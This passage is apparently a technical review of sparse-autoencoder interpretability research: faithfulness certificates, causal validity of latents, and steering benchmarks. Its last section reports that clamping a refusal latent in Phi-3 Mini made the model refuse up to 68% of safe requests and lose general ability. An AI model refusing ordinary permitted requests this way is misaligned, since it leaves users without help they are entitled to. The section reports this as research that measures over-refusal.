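Braun and colleagues found no difference in average readability scores between the standard SAE and the version with the penalty on later layers when the two had similar numbers of active latents. When the two had similar downstream losses, the version with the penalty was more readable in two of the three layers tested. But they scored descriptions of latents only on passages where those latents fire strongly, which can inflate the scores.

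End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long in their experiments. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit in less time by training on squared error first and adding a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. The method rescales the KL term at each step to match the squared error, so that neither dominates. It cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%, which would reduce the 0.4 in the invented case to between 0.2 and 0.32. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels, but did worse with only 20 active latents per token.

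A very small correction to the SAE's output captured more than half of this gain. Karvonen takes this as a sign that standard SAEs share an easily corrected error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*, from the same year, instead reduces the loss by making small changes to the target model while keeping the SAE fixed.

Better predictions did not reliably make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, the short KL stage improved the scores of SAEs with an L1 penalty on finding single latents that detect a labelled concept, and on changing one fact about something (such as a city's country) without changing others. It lowered their scores on removing a misleading association from a classifier by ablating latents. A lower downstream loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE will be better for editing a model through its latents.

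### A certificate for SAE faithfulness

Researchers measure downstream loss on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens*, ask when such a sample supports a guarantee about all text from the same source. They derive an upper limit on the original model's expected loss that depends on how well the model predicts with the SAE inserted. If the limit is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability, they count the SAE as preserving enough predictive information to certify the model.

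First they run the SAE on separate calibration text and collect every latent that becomes active into a pool. They then insert an SAE restricted to this pool and measure three quantities on new text:

original model's expected loss ≤ loss with the restricted SAE + average change in loss from the full SAE + Δ · (share of cases that need a latent outside the pool) + sampling allowance

Here Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, giving each equal weight. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, and it also assumes that the test passages are independent samples from one source and that the model, SAE and pool are fixed before testing.

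For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test passages, the four terms are about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, for a total of 7.9 bits, well below the 17.0 bits of uniform guessing. SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also passed. A stricter version, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, gave limits much closer to uniform guessing, but all three models passed it too.

Results for Llama depended heavily on the layer. The original model's loss is 5.3 bits, and it scores 63% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion on which guessing gives 25%:

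| Layer | Loss with SAE (bits) | KL (bits) | Same top token | HellaSwag | Passages needed for strict certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 1% | 27% | never passes |
| 12 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 15% | 31% | never passes |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 36% | 44% | 450,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 67% | 58% | 10,000 |

Errors at early layers started larger and grew more as later layers processed them. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers, so this is not a general rule. The passages were only 32 tokens long. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 active latents per token for every SAE, although the Llama SAEs were built for 192, and this may partly explain the poor early-layer results.

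The certificate is easy to pass: the SAE at layer 20 does so even though the model's top choice matches the original only 36% of the time. Testing the model without an SAE also gives a tighter bound on its loss. A failure is more informative than a pass because it means the measured reconstruction, with the settings used, is too poor to support even this weak guarantee. The terms of the sum also help locate the cause, since a rare latent missing from the pool and a bad reconstruction add to different terms.

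### Preserving outputs with the wrong latents

A low average loss can hide a failure on rare text. If an SAE omits a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. Bushnaq also suspects that the same KL divergence means more lost structure in a larger model, because a small part of its machinery may be enough to predict most common tokens.

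Even perfect reconstruction on all text would not show that the latents are the right ones. Bushnaq points out that the network's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly. Sparsity alone doesn't solve this. Gao and colleagues note that an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, with one active at a time, and reveal no structure. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that randomly swapping which direction each latent adds greatly increased the change in loss, so the learned pairing matters. But they acknowledge that swapping could have the same effect on a dictionary with no readable latents.

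A dictionary can also combine accurate labels with exact reconstruction and still divide the activation wrongly. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks how French a text is and the second how polite it is, and the first is always at least as large as the second. The natural directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE could instead learn (1, 0) and (1, 1), and write the activation (3, 1) as

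2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (1, 1)

The reconstruction is exact, so the downstream loss and the KL divergence are zero. This dictionary never uses more active latents than the natural one, and it uses fewer when the two entries are equal, so a sparsity penalty can favor it. Its second latent fires exactly when the text is polite, so the label "polite text" would get a perfect readability score. But ablating that latent changes the activation from (3, 1) to (2, 0), which removes the politeness and a third of the French.

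## Why knowing when a feature fires does not settle what it causes

A latent has causal validity if intervening on it changes the target model's behavior in the way its description implies. If the label is "the Golden Gate Bridge", increasing the latent's activation should make the model write about the bridge more, and ablating it should make the model write about the bridge less. A readability score can't establish this, because it only measures how well the description matches when the latent fires.

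A description of when a unit fires can miss its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Checking the outputs too would have fixed that description, but even complete records of activations and outputs may not determine what an intervention would do.

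### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, and y is 0 on every prompt a researcher has collected. One model's output is x and another's is x + 5y. The two models give the same output on all of these prompts, so correlations, differences between averages and regression slopes are the same for both. If the researcher then adds 1 to y, the first model's output doesn't change, while the second's rises by 5.

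This problem can arise with a latent whose label is accurate. Suppose the latent's direction is (0.8, 0.6). Only x varies on the collected prompts, so the latent fires when x is large, and the label "large x" predicts well when it fires. Steering by one unit adds 0.8 to x and 0.6 to y. The output rises by 0.8 in one model and by 3.8 in the other, and the researcher can't tell from the prompts which model they have.

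In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let H be the activation, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention adds. Their measure of the edit's effect is the intervention attribution:

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

For F(x, y) = x + 5y, the gradient ∇F is (1, 5), so adding 1 to y has an attribution of 5. For curved functions, the attribution is a first-order estimate, accurate only for small edits.

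Let V be the set of directions along which the observed activations differ from one another. If the average edit does not lie entirely within V, the same data are compatible with every possible attribution, whether positive, negative or zero. To see why, pick an observed activation x₁ and a vector ζ at right angles to V, and replace F with

F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For every observed activation, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the data stay the same. But the gradient changes by ζ, so the attribution changes by the product of ζ and the average edit. Scaling ζ can therefore produce any attribution. In the two-entry example, V is the x-axis and ζ is (0, 5).

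The proof assumes that F is smooth, that the recorded outputs come from the model itself, and that the edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. It also assumes that adding a linear function to any candidate for F gives another acceptable candidate. This last assumption is the easiest to dispute, since someone who knew enough about how networks compute might rule some candidates out. Limiting how sharply the slope of F can change would not rule out the new candidate, because the added linear function has a constant slope.

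More varied prompts also enlarge V, and the result doesn't cover edits that stay inside V. But in practice V can be very small. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions in a space of thousands, and almost the whole length of a typical steering edit lay outside it.

### Why a probe predicts the wrong effect

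Researchers have the network, so they don't have to guess F from data. They can get the gradient with one backward pass per prompt, which is the same calculation used in training. Guo and colleagues used gradients to work out why predictions based on observation go wrong.

Their example of such a prediction comes from a linear probe, a regression of the output on how far the activation at the last token points along the latent's direction. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average edit gives a predicted change, ρ. The gap between this prediction and the attribution is exactly

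ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Guo and colleagues give a small example in which each term is the only cause of the gap:

| Term | Data | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | x and y are always equal | y | Add 1 to x | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

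The Stein residual comes from curvature. A straight line through the two observed points of x³ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The omitted-variable term arises because x rises whenever y does, so the probe's estimate for x includes an effect of y. The covariance matters when an edit is largest where the output is most sensitive. For example, setting x to 0 changes nothing when x is already 0, but lowers x by 2 when x is 2, where the curve is steeper.

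The last example also shows a weakness of the attribution. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0 in one case and 1 in the other, an average of 0.5, as the probe predicted. The attribution is twice as large because it extends the slope at x = 2 in a straight line to x = 0.

In SAEs, a common cause of the gap is that a latent fires on earlier tokens while the probe uses only the last one. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, 29% to 37% of all ablations tested had a non-negligible attribution even though the probe predicted essentially no change. Averaging over all tokens almost eliminated these cases, but the attribution was typically only 6% to 30% of what the averaged probes predicted.

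### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic.

They selected the latents with the largest probe slopes and steered each by a small amount. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size. The probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Some of this gap could have been noise because the groups of prompts were small, but simulations with only noise never produced a gap as large. Noise could explain many of the wrong signs, however. The slope and the attribution had opposite signs in 22 of the 80 cases where both were clearly different from zero.

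Very small steps favor the gradient, since that is where a first-order estimate should work. Setting a single latent to zero is a harder test:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient has the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe has the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Gradient's correlation with the real effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
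| Probe's correlation with the real effect | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive on the last token, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Its sign accuracy of 17% to 35% therefore doesn't mean that it did worse than a coin toss. The gradient clearly did better than the probe on correlation, though on the Gemma models it predicted the size of effects only moderately well.

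Gradients also correctly predicted that the 23rd-ranked latent would matter more than the top-ranked one in the "Turkish" example from the opening section. In standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, the gradient predicted a rise of 0.012 from ablating the top-ranked latent and 0.224 from ablating the 23rd. The measured rises were 0.015 and 0.201. The estimate was less accurate when Guo and colleagues ablated ten latents chosen by attribution, where the predicted rise was 0.479 and the measured rise was 0.381. They selected this example under a rule that required the attribution-chosen latents to do better, so it illustrates the method but is not independent evidence for it.

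A fairer comparison used separate prompts for choosing latents and for testing them. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than ablating those chosen by correlation. It also had a larger effect than ablating the sets found by the statistical search from the "Turkish" example in 23 of the 28 combinations, but that advantage was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

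### Where the gradient stops working

First-order estimates become less accurate as edits get larger. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a latent's maximum activation, the real effect per unit differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this happened in 65% to 74% of cases.

The gradient also became less useful for choosing latents as the steps grew. With small steps, it identified the latent with the strongest steering effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 combinations at the maximum activation and in 5 at five times the maximum, where random choice would succeed in about 3. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration clamped its latent to ten times the maximum. For edits that large, the only reliable way to learn the effect is to make the edit and run the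 model.

Even an accurate attribution only estimates a feature's effect on the output the researcher selects, such as the log-probability of "Turkish". To test whether the feature's label is causally valid, the researcher also has to work out which outputs should change if the label is correct, and which should stay the same.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

Researchers sometimes skip interventions and instead check whether a latent's direction matches a feature's known direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal tested this shortcut on a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 numbers, representing 22 features well and dropping the other 10. Bal matched each of the 22 to the latent with the closest direction and counted it as recovered if their cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was at least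 0.90.

Bal then ablated the matched latent when its feature was present and forced it on when the feature was absent. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. The same was true of 17 of 22 in a deliberately degraded SAE.

The paper's abstract describes those 17 as 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. But the 22 features used to calculate that percentage include matches below the threshold, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing it. Bal later retrained both SAEs with reproducible settings. This time, 22 features passed the threshold in the good SAE, and the matched latents were inert for 2 of them (9%). In the degraded SAE, 18 features passed, and the matched latents were inert for 3 of them (17%). These percentages are better estimates of how often a match that passes the threshold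 is inert.

A mistake in Bal's first steering code helps explain the failures. Because the matching ignores sign, a latent that points exactly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match. The code always pushed latents upward, even when they pointed the wrong way. In a test case, this had exactly zero effect because the toy network sets negative outputs to zero. Bal fixed the code by recording the sign of each match.

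All five inert matches in the repeat audit involved opposite directions. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has (−1, 0), and a latent has (1, 0). When B is present, the encoder computes −1 and sets the latent to zero, so the latent never fires for B and ablating it has no effect. But forcing the latent to −1 adds (−1, 0), which is B's direction. In one of Bal's cases, the latent never fired for its feature, yet steering it with the correct sign changed that feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average.

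A matching rule that took sign into account would eliminate these five failures, since it would not count a cosine of −0.9997 as a match. The repeat audit is therefore stronger evidence against ignoring sign than against matching directions in general. A latent can also fail because a TopK SAE allows only a limited number of latents to be active at once, and others repeatedly have higher activations. The repeat audit found only one such case above the threshold, and it appeared only in some software builds.

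Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, but for one of those seven, the matched latent never fired. Seven is too few to estimate a failure rate, but the check is easy to run. It only requires running some inputs that contain the feature and counting how often the latent fires.

### Latents whose effects change with the context

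A latent can fire reliably and affect the model's output without having the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated individual latents of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each. They calculated how each ablation changed the scores of all possible next tokens, then compared these changes across contexts.

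One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between the changes that ablating a latent causes in different contexts. If ablating it always lowers "Paris" and nothing else, the average is 1. Ablating a latent that helps the model copy an earlier word might instead lower "apple" in one context, "car" in another and "ring" in a third. The changes to those three words would be (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), so their average similarity would be 0.

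Hoang and colleagues studied latents that help to edit which country a city belongs to, and latents that are active in almost every example of a task the prompt itself defines, such as copying or following a made-up rule. Adding up the results for three SAE designs, and leaving out latents with too few measurable effects, gives:

| Effects across contexts | City facts | Tasks defined in the prompt |
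|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| A few directions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No shape met the criteria | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |
| Other shapes | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |

The latents for prompt-defined tasks clearly affect performance. In one task, the model must find which trigger words appear in a list and give the label the prompt assigned to them. Ablating nine latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating other sets of nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average.

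A latent's label can be correct even if ablating the latent has different effects in different contexts. If the label is "copy the word that followed this phrase earlier", ablation should make a different word less likely in each context. A test of that label has to predict the right word for each prompt, and a single steering direction is unlikely to reproduce the copying.

Comparing the scores of all tokens is also a demanding test. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might raise the score of "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. The two changes would point in different directions even if both lowered the score of "France". More than half of the latents fitted none of the defined shapes, so the table is better evidence that fixed directions are rare than of what most latents do instead.

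### Edits that take the model outside its normal range

One objection to intervention tests is that they push activations to places the target model never reaches by itself. A failed test may then reveal how the model handles a strange activation, and the label could still be right. Suppose a latent's value z stays between 0 and 4 on ordinary text, and later layers compute

ReLU(z) − 2 · ReLU(z − 4)

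Throughout the normal range, raising z raises the output by the same amount, which matches the label. Clamping z to 10 gives 10 − 12 = −2, so a researcher who tests only that value would conclude that the latent has the opposite effect.

Measurements by Guo and colleagues give this objection some support, since steering edits lay almost entirely outside the directions in which their observed activations varied. Those directions came from a few prompts at a time, so activations may well vary in other directions on different text. Gradients avoid part of the problem because they are computed at activations that really occur, but they can still measure the model's sensitivity to a direction in which real activations never vary.

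A successful intervention can mislead for the same reason. In the patching example by Lamsiyah and colleagues from the opening section, the model adds the second and third entries, but the patch changes the output through the second, which is 0 for both inputs. The inputs differ only along (2, 0, 1), so the patch, which runs along (1, 1, 0), lies outside V. A model that used only the third entry would give the same output as this model on each input, but the patch would have no effect on it. The illusion is therefore a case of non-identification, because the patch's effect depends on how the model uses the second entry, and the two inputs don't determine that.

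Successful steering alone also doesn't show which direction normally carries the information in the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large sets of different steering vectors produce indistinguishable behavior. For example, if the output is x + 5y, adding 5 to x has the same effect as adding 1 to y, so someone who only wants that effect can use either.

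The objection is strongest against tests at extreme values. It is much weaker if a latent is tested at values it takes on ordinary text, in contexts where its label predicts a visible effect, and neither ablation nor patching from a natural prompt has the predicted effect. There is then little reason to keep claiming that the label is causally valid. Tests at extreme values still matter to someone who plans to steer at ten times the normal maximum and needs to know what happens there, even if the result reveals nothing about the latent's usual role.

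### One vector that steers four tasks

The strength at which a direction is added can determine which behavior it produces, as well as how much of it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. One of the tasks is writing responses with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward a third, unrelated task.

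These results contradict two common assumptions: that a longer vector means more of the same feature, and that adding two vectors combines their features. Ordinary network components are enough to break the first assumption. If α is the steering strength, three ReLU units can compute

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 · ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

This combination's output is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and falls back to 0 at 3, where it stays. A network with several such combinations, each active over a different range of strengths, could respond to one direction in several unrelated ways. Hewitt's experiments don't establish that language models use this mechanism.

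Hewitt anticipates the objection that vectors trained to behave this way are unnatural and don't represent real features. He sees no reason to consider SAE directions or differences between average activations more natural, and asks critics to define the distinction precisely. The challenge is fair, but Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, whereas an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely. His result proves that such directions exist but doesn't show that SAE latents commonly behave like them. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

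The result still shows that a latent tested at one strength may do something different at another. It also means that testing two latents separately isn't enough for someone who plans to steer with both at once.

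## Steering success and how well readability predicts it

Someone who steers a model usually wants it to express a concept, still do what the user asked, and write normal text. Researchers often measure all three with AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs first scored far below simpler methods. More readable SAEs tend to score somewhat better on it, but the relationship is weak.

### How AxBench scores steering

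Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents. While a model answers ordinary instructions, the experimenter steers it toward a concept. A judge model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for staying related to the instruction, and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

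score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples of both in *Steering LLMs?*. They steered Gemma-2-9B with a latent for alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. The judge gave the answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 1.5. When they steered the model with a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it gave a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so it scored 0.

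Wu and colleagues reported these averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

An average of 0.165 could mean that 11% of answers score 1.5 and the rest score 0.

AxBench can miss some kinds of damage. The judge's prompt, which Wang and colleagues reprint, requires only that an answer be on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of how informative it is, so a steered model can get a sum wrong and still receive full marks.

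### How the steering strength affects the score

Steering too weakly leaves the concept out, and steering too strongly ruins the answer. An invented latent might get these ratings:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Extreme | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues found that instruction ratings fell steadily as strength increased, for every steering method. Concept ratings rose and then fell at earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at later ones.

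For each concept, AxBench tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, picked the strength with the highest score, and reported its score on five other instructions. AxBench scores therefore show how well latents steer after their strengths have been tuned. Using one strength for every latent would probably give worse results. Wang and colleagues tried only six strengths, so their scores aren't directly comparable with AxBench's.

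### Readability and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, covering three language models, five SAE architectures and six sparsity levels. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, calculated their average readability with SAEBench, and used AxBench to score steering toward the latents' descriptions.

They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the two averages across every pair of SAEs. Without ties, this is the share of pairs in which the more readable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

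Readability correlated positively with steering success in all three models, at 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Readability is therefore a weak proxy for steering success. If making an SAE more readable generally made it worse for steering, these correlations would be negative.

The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Active latents per token (L0) | Rank correlation | p-value |
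|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this far from zero if readability and steering were unrelated. Each row has only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's correlation is clearly different from zero. The correlation of −0.22 is therefore poor evidence that readability becomes harmful in denser SAEs. The six correlations average 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so part of the overall association may exist because sparser SAEs are both more readable and better for steering.

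Better descriptions alone could also produce some of the association. The AxBench judge checks for the concept named in the latent's description. If the description is wrong, the latent gets a low readability score and can also get a low steering score, even when it changes the output consistently. Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs, so their result doesn't establish that the more readable latents within one SAE steer better.

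### Input latents and output latents

A latent can be very good at detecting a concept but useless for producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input latents, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output latents, which mainly make certain tokens more likely.

To tell them apart, they first multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most favors. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firings that fall on tokens in this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent after the neutral words "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has probability p and rank r among V possible tokens, they calculate

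P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without the amplification. The score is high if amplifying the latent makes one of its listed tokens a likely next word.

One latent in Gemma-2-2B favored forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the concept. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Another latent favored forms of "hair" and had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

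Few of the latents sampled at random from every layer of two Gemma 2 models scored high on both measures. Input latents were common in the first half of the layers and output latents in the last third, while latents in the layers between tended to score low on both. Those that scored high on both often steered the model toward associated words. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

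This helps explain why readability predicts steering so weakly. An input latent can have an accurate description, yet steering with it may not make the model produce the described concept.

AxBench has similar evidence. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the latents ranked text with the concept above text without it 92% of the time, up from 70%, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes detected concepts even better, at 94%, but steered worse than either set of latents.

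### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

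The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the gain was already there before filtering. It suggests that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the higher unfiltered scores. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose latents failed the test, whereas the LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts. The filtered score is therefore most relevant to someone who can choose among latents that work, rather than someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept, whose latent may have failed.

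Wang and colleagues proposed another filter, the change in token confidence. In the version they used, confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely next token:

C = −log(highest probability)

If amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. Latents are ranked by the size of this change in either direction. The measure ignores which token becomes more likely, so a latent can rank highly even if its effect doesn't match its description.

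Both filters improved steering on all three models:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

In their ICLR abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score. The averages in the table imply smaller gains, of 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new latents.

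They conclude that the correlation between readability and steering disappears after this selection. But the figure they give, −0.069 with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07, is the correlation between readability and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score after selection. For example, if selection raises a more readable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less readable one from 0.10 to 0.20, both gain 100%, but the more readable SAE still steers twice as well. Readability may therefore still matter among the latents that steer best, even though it doesn't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection.

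Many steering methods add up a set of latents, chosen by how differently they fire on examples with and without the wanted behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) found that this can miss useful latents, because SAEs often split one concept among several latents with similar directions, and some of these rank low. In 24 comparisons, replacing part of the top-ranked set with latents whose directions were close to the highest-ranked ones raised success rates by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. Splitting therefore seems to contribute to steering failures, but usually only a little.

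### Dictionary or labels

Wu and colleagues partly blamed their low SAE scores on the descriptions, which often named specific words and missed more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in May 2026 by relabeling latents in Gemma-2-9B.

They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts by topic. For each latent and tag, they checked how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired. A latent that fires often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others would get the label "baseball". They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

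With these labels, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, though prompting still did better. But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The study shows that some SAE latents can steer much better than the first AxBench results suggested, but not that they match LoRA on the same concepts.

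Simpler labels can't easily explain the whole improvement. Prompting had much higher concept ratings than SAE steering with the original descriptions, but most of that gap closed with the new labels. If the judge had merely found the new labels easier to recognize, both methods should have benefited.

Choosing better latents also helped. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original descriptions of their selected latents, these latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones. This remained true without the output-score filter, which had only a modest effect in their experiments. Matching latents to topics that people discuss at length may itself have excluded many latents that only detect a word.

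Some low steering scores come from errors by the judge, which better labels can't prevent. Steering with a latent labeled "cavalry" led the model to explain "The chicken is ready to eat" with a sentence about a hungry horse, but the judge rated the concept 0. With a latent labeled "training", the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge again gave a 0.

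These results don't rule out faults in the dictionary itself. The SAEs had about 131,000 latents, and finding 50 good matches doesn't show that there is a useful latent for any concept a person might choose. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different public set of SAEs. Those SAEs may be at fault, or the method may depend on settings they had tuned on Gemma. For Gemma 2, labels and selection appear to explain a large part of the original low score, but nobody has yet run all the methods on the same relabeled concepts.

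Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with more active latents per token could steer about as well as very sparse ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the strong correlation that Wang and colleagues found only at low L0, because that correlation was between average readability and average steering, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well a selected group of latents steered.

### Loss of general ability

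Steering can also harm abilities that have nothing to do with the chosen concept. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They picked the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests and clamped it to 10 or 12:

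| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The table shows refusals on Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised attacks. Some increase in refusals of safe requests is unsurprising, but the drop in knowledge and math scores is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no cases where the steered model refused a benchmark question. It answered more of them wrongly, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than any other.

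Steering with a latent for Western philosophy lowered benchmark scores about as much as steering with a refusal latent did, or more, so the damage wasn't specific to refusal. Amplifying a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its math score from 78.9% to 60.7%. O'Brien and colleagues kept the SAE's reconstruction error when they steered, so losing that part of the activation can't have caused the lower scores.

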